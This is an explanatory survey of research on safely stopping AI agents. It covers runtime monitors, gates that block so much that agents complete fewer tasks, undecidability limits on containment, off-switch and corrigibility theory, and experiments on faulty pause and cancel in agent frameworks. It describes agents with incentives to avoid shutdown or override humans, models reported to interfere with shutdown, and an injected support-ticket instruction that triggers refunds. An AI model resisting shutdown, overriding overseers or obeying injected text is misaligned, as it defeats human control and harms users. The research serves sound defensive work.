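The monitor matters more for safety than the proof does. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10. Adding the monitor and a library of ready-made partial plans brought them to zero. Soteria also costs more when the agent must replan at each turn of a conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, each airline task costs about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards.

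When a tool returns something its description rules out, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof no longer applies. If this happens after a payment, the agent will have paid without completing the rest of the plan. A checked fallback would also have to cover that case.

### Predicting violations before they happen

AgentSpec reacts when a violation is imminent or has already happened. Members of the same research group later developed *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe and intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold. ProbGuard learns a Markov model from recorded runs, much as Baheri and Wei do, but its model includes the agent's own patterns of behavior, so its predictions may not hold for a different agent.

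ProbGuard was tested in seven simulated driving scenarios, using a conventional driving system instead of a language model. When it was set to intervene if the probability of safety fell below 30 per cent, it raised no false alarms on a set of safe drives. Its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but caused false alarms in all the safe scenarios.

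The prediction takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would expire before the computer had finished calculating it. Even the 0.34-second warning for one of the collisions is little use to a car that needs five seconds to stop. To support a safe stop, a predictor must always give at least as much warning as the fallback needs, and an average warning time doesn't establish that it does.

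Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.4 per cent of its tasks. With the strictest setting, halting the robot at each alarm cut unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but the robot completed only 10.4 per cent of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead warned GPT-4o-mini and let it reconsider, the robot completed 47.7 per cent of its tasks and 14.1 per cent of runs were unsafe. With stored results, each decision took under 50 milliseconds.

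They learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. They calculated that a formal guarantee for the household robot would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, so these results are experimental evidence, not a proof.

### Risk over many runs

A bound for one task says little about an agent that works unattended for months. If each run independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful run in $N$ is

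$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that a safeguard that works 95 per cent of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 runs. The same arithmetic applies to Baheri and Wei's certificate if each run is a new task. To keep the total risk over 14 tasks at 5 per cent, the limit per task would have to be about 0.37 per cent.

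Real failures needn't be independent. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, attacks succeeded against an ordinary safeguard in 2.9 per cent of cases within 5 runs, 6.2 per cent within 10, and still 6.2 per cent within 20. The formula, fitted to the 5-run result, gives about 11 per cent for 20 runs.

They are more concerned about safeguards that forget everything between runs, because an attacker can then spread an attack over several. Their system, LoopHarness, keeps its safety records from one run to the next. It halts the agent when the number of suspicious irreversible actions reaches a budget $B$. If the agent can take at most $m$ irreversible actions per run, and a checker detects unauthorised actions that look legitimate with probability at least $\delta_M$ per run, then the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

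$$B+m-1+\frac{m}{\delta_M}.$$

With $B=3$, $m=2$ and $\delta_M=0.5$, this comes to eight, however long the agent runs. The result requires complete mediation of irreversible actions and a checker whose detection rate never falls below $\delta_M$, which is hard to verify against an adaptive attacker. It also only limits the damage. A shop might tolerate eight wrong payments, but the safe-stop invariant rules out even one harmful payment.

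A gate that remembers risk needs a safe way to reopen. In one test, a suspicious event raised a risk score to 0.8, and the gate stayed shut while the score was at least 0.5. When the score fell by 30 per cent per run, an attacker could wait two runs, after which 97 per cent of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when the score never fell, but the tested system had no way to clear the score, so a single alarm could block legitimate work indefinitely. Wu and colleagues suggest an authenticated clearance, similar to the reset that a factory machine needs after an emergency stop.

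### What blocking does to the task

Ray's experiments show that a cautious gate can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. A model with 7 billion parameters ran 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a smaller model judging its calls. The judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78 per cent of all calls, and task completion fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 per cent of calls and barely affected completion, but 30 attacks succeeded. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In 389 matched episodes, the stricter judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present.

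*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a more extreme case. In simulated customer service, a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. Blocking unsafe actions one by one therefore doesn't ensure that the whole task ends safely.

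Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it rests on one study, *The Verifier Tax* (2026). Other results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the safeguard and on what the agent can do after a refusal. Soteria blocked every violation it had rules for, while the strongest model still completed most airline and retail tasks. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against manipulative users. One guard blocked 7.1 per cent of the calls it checked, and 100 of the 109 episodes with a block still ended in the state the benchmark defines as safe.

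*The Verifier Tax* counts safe completions, while TACT-Bench measures the state in which an episode ends, which is closer to what a safe stop requires. An agent that refuses a refund and leaves the account untouched has failed its task but stopped safely. Counting only safe completions would score it no better than an agent that issued half the refund and then got stuck.

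## Proofs of limits: undecidable questions and agents with reasons to avoid shutdown

Designers can build a gate without understanding the model behind it. A more ambitious approach would be to examine the agent's program in advance and prove that it will never do harm, so that it could work without a gate. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general method can do this. More recent proofs identify conditions under which an agent that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent its operator from stopping it.

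### Questions that no program can answer

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had written such a program, called Halts. A programmer could then write another, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to predict whether P finishes when given its own text as input. If Halts predicts that P finishes, Contrary loops forever. If Halts predicts that P loops forever, Contrary finishes. When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts cannot be correct in every case.

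Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that loops silently forever lacks the property, and some program G has it. To find out whether a program T finishes on input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I silently and then behaves like G. The new program has the property if T finishes, and otherwise it loops silently and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If silent looping has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

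Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the argument to harm by making G a routine that harms people. They call the combined program HaltHarm. If a checker called Harm existed, it would satisfy

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\mathrm{HaltHarm},(T,I))=\text{true}\iff T\text{ halts on }I,$$

so no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm someone.

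### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. This conclusion requires the extra assumption that the machine can run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a machine limited to such programs couldn't help with problems like epidemics and poverty, and that any checker for an unrestricted machine will have an error rate above zero.

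*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2021, points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

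CSER's logic is right, but it helps little with a large trained model that nobody designed to be easy to verify. A car in an inevitable collision state will crash under any controller, whereas a designer can often avoid an undecidable question by writing a different program. A checker can also answer "don't know". If it always gives one of its answers and never approves a harmful program, it must fail to approve some harmless ones, because otherwise it would decide a question that Rice's theorem proves undecidable.

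### What a timer settles

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always halt. One pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes because it has a fixed number of operations, so an inspector could in principle test every input. But a 100-character prompt, at 8 bits per character, allows more than $10^{240}$ inputs, which is too many to test. Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

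An agent runs its model in a loop, and nothing guarantees that the loop ends. One remedy is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

Such a timer can end any computation, including one that would otherwise loop forever. The stop is safe if no harm comes before the timer runs out, and with a fixed limit, whether this holds is decidable in principle. For example, if HaltHarm may run for only 1,000 steps, an inspector can run T in isolation for 1,000 steps and see whether it finishes early enough for the harmful routine to start. If the agent uses tools, the inspector must also know every response the tools might give. If there is no fixed limit and the operator presses a button at some point, no program can determine for every agent whether harm could come first.

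A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Melo and colleagues give $2^{80}$ as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 38 million years to examine that many. They also acknowledge that halting makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned with human values, but does not make it aligned. The stop may also be unsafe, since the counter may run out halfway through a record in the database migration.

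### Limiting actions instead of examining programs

A gate avoids Rice's theorem because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent's program will do. Suppose a gate permits an agent only to read public files and write to a scratch directory, and neither action can harm anyone. Then every program behind that gate is harmless, whether or not it ever finishes. Harmlessness is therefore a trivial property of these systems, and the theorem doesn't apply. Similarly, the malicious planner in the Munich car was harmless because it could steer the car only along trajectories that the safety layer had verified.

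The gate limits what the agent can do. An agent that cannot send e-mails cannot complete the migration. If the gate permits e-mails, it needs a reliable way to assess their contents. If it permits the agent to run a script, the agent can write any program, and the undecidable question returns unless the script's effects must also pass the gate. Alfonseca and colleagues object to this loss of capability, not to the logic. The size of the loss depends on the task.

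### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the agent leaves the timer and the gate alone. An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to interfere with them, even without a survival instinct, because it usually cannot achieve the goal once someone switches it off. In the models below, a goal is a quantity that the agent's choices maximise. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026, cited in *ShutdownMod*, 2026) found that some frontier language models interfere with shutdown in controlled tests.

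Melo and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with running time, such as $\alpha e^{\beta t}$, from the agent's reward. If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ per minute, and no task is worth more than 100 points, then after about 46 minutes the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain. But after five minutes the penalty is less than 2 points, so an agent in the middle of a valuable task still has a reason to prevent its operator from stopping it.

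In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The model assumes that the robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

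Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, because such a human blocks the action only when it is bad. They also prove that the robot strictly gains by deferring if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

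If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, deferring yields

$$0.6\,(1-p)\cdot 10-0.4\,p\cdot 10=6-10p .$$

This is better than acting at once only while $p$ is below 0.4. In general, if the action is good with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half, the robot defers only while $p<1-q$. Since $1-q$ is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts, the robot defers only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good would override a human who errs one time in ten.

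A robot therefore has less reason to let a human switch it off when it is more confident about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes another way, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

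The game gives switching off a value of zero, whatever the robot is doing at the time. Suppose instead that switching it off leaves a database half-migrated, an outcome worth −5. Deferring then yields $4-11p$, which is better than acting only when $p$ is below about 0.18. A badly prepared stop more than halves the rate of human error that the robot will tolerate. In this model, a good fallback limits the damage from a stop and gives the agent more reason to allow one.

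*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and deferring to situations with many steps. In its model, the agent is willing to defer because of rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about the human's wishes, so the result depends on whether training produced the right rewards.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

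Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of part of its surroundings. An agent is *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions don't prevent it from learning to act as well as it would with no further interruptions. They assume that the agent's reward function correctly describes the task and that interruptions are not part of that task.

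Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

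Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if the robot doesn't take it, whereas Sarsa uses the action the robot takes there. Suppose the robot is outside in the rain, where carrying on is worth 1 and the forced stop is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values the trip at 1, so the robot goes outside. Sarsa values it at 0.5, less than sorting boxes, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own uninterrupted behaviour. Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

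A robot using Q-learning can learn that carrying on in the rain is worth 1 only if it sometimes gets to try it. The proof therefore requires the stop button to fail occasionally during learning. In one version, the button works at step $t$ with probability $1-c/\ln t$. With $c=1$, it still fails about one time in 14 after a million steps. A designer can reduce this to about one in 1,400 by choosing $c=0.01$, but the proof doesn't allow a button that always works from the start, which is hard to accept for a robot near a cliff.

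The main theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible actions. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that may make permanent mistakes, but no computer could run it. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include most reinforcement learning for language models, can be safely interruptible.

A safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption will come, so it has no reason to prepare for one. The migration agent would delete originals as soon as that was efficient, even if a sudden stop would then leave the records in a mess. Orseau and Armstrong say that a related problem, scheduled shutdowns where the agent should put its work in order beforehand, may need a completely different solution. A safe stop needs an agent that takes possible interruptions into account without trying to avoid them.

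### Indifference and missing preferences

In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed five criteria for a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. It should shut down when asked, not prevent people from pressing its off switch, not cause the switch to be pressed, create only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its task normally. They tried to meet such criteria by changing the agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

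A simple version of indifference compensates the agent for being stopped. Suppose an agent expects 8 points from finishing its task and none from shutdown. If the designer adds 8 points for shutdown, the agent has no reason to prevent it. With 7 points, it would still prefer to finish, and with 9 it would prefer to shut down. Even with exactly 8, it has no reason to keep the shutdown switch working, and a small gain from disabling the switch would be enough reason to do so.

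Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that this difficulty affects a wide class of agents. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent compares the range of outcomes it predicts with the press to the range it predicts without it, then reliably causes or prevents the press depending on which range it prefers.

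The theorem applies whatever the agent's goal is, but it makes assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning. The agent's preference between two options must not depend on which other options are available, its preferences must not form a cycle, and it must prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. It must also plan by working backwards from the end. Such an agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two ranges of outcomes.

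An agent with no preference between finishing and shutdown may be indifferent, or its preferences may have a gap, so that it doesn't rank the two options at all. An extra point for finishing makes an indifferent agent prefer to finish, but need not change anything for an agent with a gap. Thornley's later work proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for gaps in preferences, and requires the agent to work effectively while it runs and neither block nor force shutdown.

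Theorems of this kind don't establish that real agents will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues argued that agents tend to avoid it under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave from facts about most goals. This resembles CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs, and it is a fair criticism of any argument that real agents will avoid shutdown because most imaginable ones would. But anyone who has to guarantee a stop needs to know that their particular agent won't avoid shutdown.

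### Obedience as the first priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own rewards, and some disasters earn positive reward. The proposed alternative gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority:

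1. Wait for a person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. Suppose the first goal has weight 100, and the task, which comes last, has weight 1 and scores between −10 and +10. The first goal scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so waiting adds 200 points more than acting, while the task can change the total by at most 20. The agent therefore defers even to a human who is wrong nine times out of ten, whereas the robot in the off-switch game would override that person.

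Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal agent with these goals defers, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. The proof is sound if the agent has these goals, but giving it the first goal already assumes most of the conclusion. That goal also requires the agent to ask permission for every action. At five seconds per approval, someone supervising the migration of 10,000 records would spend nearly 14 hours approving actions, so the system would hardly be autonomous.

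A second theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in learning the goals. Its conditions are very restrictive. It requires three safety margins $\Delta_1,\Delta_2,\Delta_3$, calculated from the weights, all to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward in the next round counts relative to one now, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The third margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$. But $B_{\max}$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$, because $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $1>8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which means $\gamma<1/9$. An agent this short-sighted gives a reward two rounds away about 1 per cent of its present value, so it could hardly plan a long task.

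The bound on the probability of failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma=0.1$ and ten rounds, the bound multiplies the learning error, relative to the safety margins, by about 1.1 billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a realistic agent. Nayebi acknowledges that reliable measures of honesty and side effects don't yet exist for agents that use tools for hours.

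Even a corrigible agent can do harm on average, as Nayebi shows. To rule this out, Nayebi relies on two conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The human must be vigilant enough to stop the agent whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and shutting down at the start must not be harmful on average. The second condition could fail for an agent that takes over a half-finished migration, because shutting down before it does anything could itself do harm.

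An attacker might also overwrite the agent's goals. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designs a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key elements, but proves that it works only in "non-hostile universes". Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever violate the criteria. As in HaltHarm, the proof uses an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes.

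Nayebi then limits the inspection to a fixed number of steps and claims that a randomised algorithm can efficiently determine whether the probability of a violation within those steps is zero. This claim seems too strong as stated. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a hard puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Determining whether it can ever misbehave means determining whether the puzzle has a solution, and no known method does this efficiently for all such puzzles. Sampling supports only a weaker conclusion. If an inspector watches 3,000 independent runs and sees no violation, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the agent meets the same conditions in use as in the test.

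## Experiments: do pause, cancel and timeout stop an agent's effects?

The proofs about gates assume that a blocked call has no effect. In practice, many developers leave the blocking to an agent framework, a software library that runs an agent's tool calls and has its own pause, cancel and timeout functions. In the July 2026 preprint *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan tested these functions in six open-source frameworks and found that none of the six stopped effects in every case.

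### What Khan tested

Khan checked four requirements that an operator would probably take for granted:

1. No action that needs approval runs while the agent is paused.
2. A rejected action never runs.
3. An action runs at most once, even if the agent pauses and resumes.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout.

The main tests used fixed scripts in place of the language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. The scripted tools wrote to a log, which showed when each action took effect and how often.

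### An action that runs during the pause

Suppose a shop's support agent decides to refund a customer and delete their account. The framework runs the two actions on parallel branches, and the developer has put an approval request on the refund branch, expecting it to pause the whole agent. The times in this example and the next two are invented.

| Time | Refund branch | Deletion branch |
|---|---|---|
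| 0 ms | Asks a person for approval | Starts the deletion |
| 50 ms | Waits | Finishes the deletion |
| 20 s | The person rejects the plan | Nothing left to stop |

Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action, and all five let the parallel action run during the pause. The sixth, CrewAI, collects feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of this comparison.

A faster reviewer wouldn't stop the parallel action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the reviewer's answer. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds in the framework LangGraph, and the action ran in all 20 trials at every length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

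Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to see whether this depended on his choice of examples. Each had three to eight nodes, including one approval request and one to three consequential actions. LangGraph works in steps and starts all the actions in a step together.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the request, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the request, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
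| After the request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The pause therefore takes effect in LangGraph only from the next step onwards. A developer can avoid the fault by giving each approval request its own step, but fewer actions then run in parallel.

### An action that runs twice

Now suppose that one function in the agent's program charges a customer and then asks a person to approve the shipment.

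| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The function charges the customer 50 dollars |
| 1 s | The function asks for approval to ship, and the agent pauses |
| 60 s | The person approves |
| 61 s | The framework restarts the function from its first line and charges the customer again |

LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, behave this way, and LangGraph's documentation warns that a resumed function starts from the beginning. Three other frameworks save completed work and didn't repeat the action. In the random workflows, LangGraph restarted the function containing the approval request all 1,000 times, but no completed action ran twice, because the actions were in other functions. Charging the customer in a separate function would prevent the double payment here too.

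### An effect that arrives after the stop

Finally, suppose that an agent uses a tool that takes three seconds to prepare and send an invoice.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The tool starts on a worker thread |
| 1 s | The operator cancels, and the framework reports that the run has stopped |
| 3 s | The worker thread sends the invoice |

A worker thread is a separate strand of the program that can do slow work while the rest carries on, and cancelling the run doesn't interrupt it. Khan found that this caused late effects in all five Python frameworks. Three of them cancelled cleanly when the tool used Python's asynchronous functions, which a program can interrupt while they are waiting. LangGraph.js let even asynchronous tools finish, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt them from outside. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on a tool's code, which an operator normally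 can't see.

A timeout causes the same problem when a clock, instead of an operator, ends the run. The frameworks differed most on this test.

| Framework | Action ran during pause | Action repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
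| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not comparable | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | No, but see below |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even from asynchronous tools | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside. CrewAI correctly reported the timeout, but only after the late work had finished and taken effect. The OpenAI software rejects a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is the most transparent of these designs because a developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

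### How often real models trigger the fault

The fault during a pause can occur only when a model proposes several actions at once. Khan ran each model 100 times on each of ten tasks and counted how often it requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14 per cent of the runs in which it requested the consequential action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. The rate varied widely by task. In a clean-up task, GPT-4o combined the requests in 75 of 100 runs and Claude in none. In a transfer task, Claude combined them in 34 of 100 runs and GPT-4o in none.

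Three other models almost never combined requests when Khan reached them through a service called OpenRouter. When he removed the consequential action and left two harmless lookups, these models requested both together in none of 90 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. This suggests that caution about the consequential action did not explain their behavior. Through a different provider, one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, combined requests in 57 of the 63 clean-up runs in which it used the consequential tool. A company that tests an agent through one provider and deploys it through another could easily misjudge this risk.

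Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

That makes 215 of 1,200 runs. Whenever a model combined the requests, the consequential action ran during the pause. With GPT-4o, the same pattern appeared in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

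These figures depend on Khan's test setup, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If a developer attaches the request to the consequential action itself, that action waits, and only the harmless lookup runs during the pause. The 215 runs are good evidence that live models produce the parallel requests that the frameworks mishandle. They don't show that 18 per cent of approvals fail in ordinary use, and Khan doesn't claim they do.

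The fault rarely appeared on realistic tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for airlines and shops. The models often looked up several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. Of the 71 turns that included a consequential action, none also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, and Claude never did.

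This behavior is specific to particular models, and the frameworks don't enforce it. When Khan wrote tasks with two independent consequences, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 60 of the 165 reference solutions need at least two changes, so such tasks are fairly common.

An attacker can also produce the dangerous combination. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. The refund went through during the pause in all 121 cases.

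### Reports from users and replies from maintainers

Khan searched the public issue trackers of all six frameworks and confirmed 13 incidents reported by other people. Six involved actions that were repeated after a run resumed, five involved parallel approval requests, and two involved cancelled runs that kept going. One LlamaIndex user, for example, reported that part of a workflow ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

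The count is a lower bound and does not measure how common the faults are. Most reports also come from the tracker with the most users. The five reports about parallel requests describe the missing barrier, but none describes its worst result, which is that a consequential action runs while the user is still deciding about another. Users may not have noticed this, or it may seldom happen.

Maintainers merged a partial fix for pauses with a single approval request and closed three related bugs in January 2026. A maintainer's request for a general solution was still open when Khan wrote. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving its progress can make a completed action run again on one machine but not on another. Several developers reproduced this on different operating systems, and contributors proposed three fixes.

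That is the closest thing to an outside replication of any of Khan's results. He wrote the preprint alone, ran the six-framework comparison himself, and built the gate that he recommends. He got the same results in at least three separate computing environments, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain them, but his own repeat runs are not a substitute for replication by another investigator.

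Narrower evidence from others supports this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a system in which an approval request can stay on the screen after the user presses Stop, and clicking Allow then runs the step. One of the paper's stop tests also failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. A developer who tests a stop function only once may easily miss a fault like that.

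### A workflow engine for comparison

Khan repeated the four tests on Temporal, an established workflow engine, because developers might respond to his findings by replacing these frameworks with such an engine. Temporal records each completed action so that it can rebuild an interrupted workflow.

Temporal passed the test for repeated actions. During an approval pause, Khan shut down the program running the workflow and had a new one rebuild the workflow from the record. The completed action did not run again. But a parallel action still ran during the pause, and an action took effect after it had timed out.

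The result for cancellation depended on *heartbeats*, regular signals that a running action sends to Temporal. An action that sent them received the cancellation and stopped without an effect. An otherwise identical action without heartbeats finished its work after the cancellation had reached the caller. Temporal's documentation states that actions have to cooperate with a cancellation, and it doesn't guarantee that an approval pause will hold up other branches. Khan therefore treats these results as a contrast, not as violations of a guarantee. But the invoice can still go out when an operator needs it stopped.

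### The gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool acts, a wrapper of about 20 lines sends SoundGate the name of the run and a label for the action, such as "refund order 17". SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with this label in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
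3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In the earlier examples, SoundGate would hold the account deletion if the developer had marked it as needing approval, and it would refuse the second $50 charge. In Khan's tests, it blocked every fault he had found in the six frameworks. When he repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause.

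The wrapper has to be placed so that the tool asks SoundGate for permission immediately before sending the invoice. If the tool asks when it starts, SoundGate releases the invoice a second before the operator cancels, and the invoice still goes out. Even with the wrapper placed correctly, a cancellation that arrives just after the release comes too late, as Khan acknowledges.

The labels need similar care. If a restarted function creates a new label for the same payment, SoundGate won't detect the duplicate. If two different refunds share a label, it will block the second one. Payments that first reserve money and then collect it need a separate label for each stage.

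SoundGate also blocks any later action by a cancelled run, so the recovery program in the database migration would have to run under its own identity.

#### Speed

On one workstation, asking SoundGate for permission took a median of about 53 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a payment request that takes 200 milliseconds. If SoundGate first writes each decision to disk so that a crash can't erase it, a single client waits about 10 milliseconds. In this mode, 128 simultaneous clients together got almost 12,000 decisions a second.

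SoundGate is slower when its copies are kept in different places. With a simulated round-trip network delay of 10 milliseconds, a single client waited a median of about 21 milliseconds and got only 26 decisions a second. That is still ample for one agent, which usually takes seconds between calls.

Khan also ran 20 τ-bench conversations with SoundGate approving every change automatically. SoundGate released all 20 changes and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each. Twenty changes are too few to rule out an occasional wrongful refusal.

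#### What Khan verified

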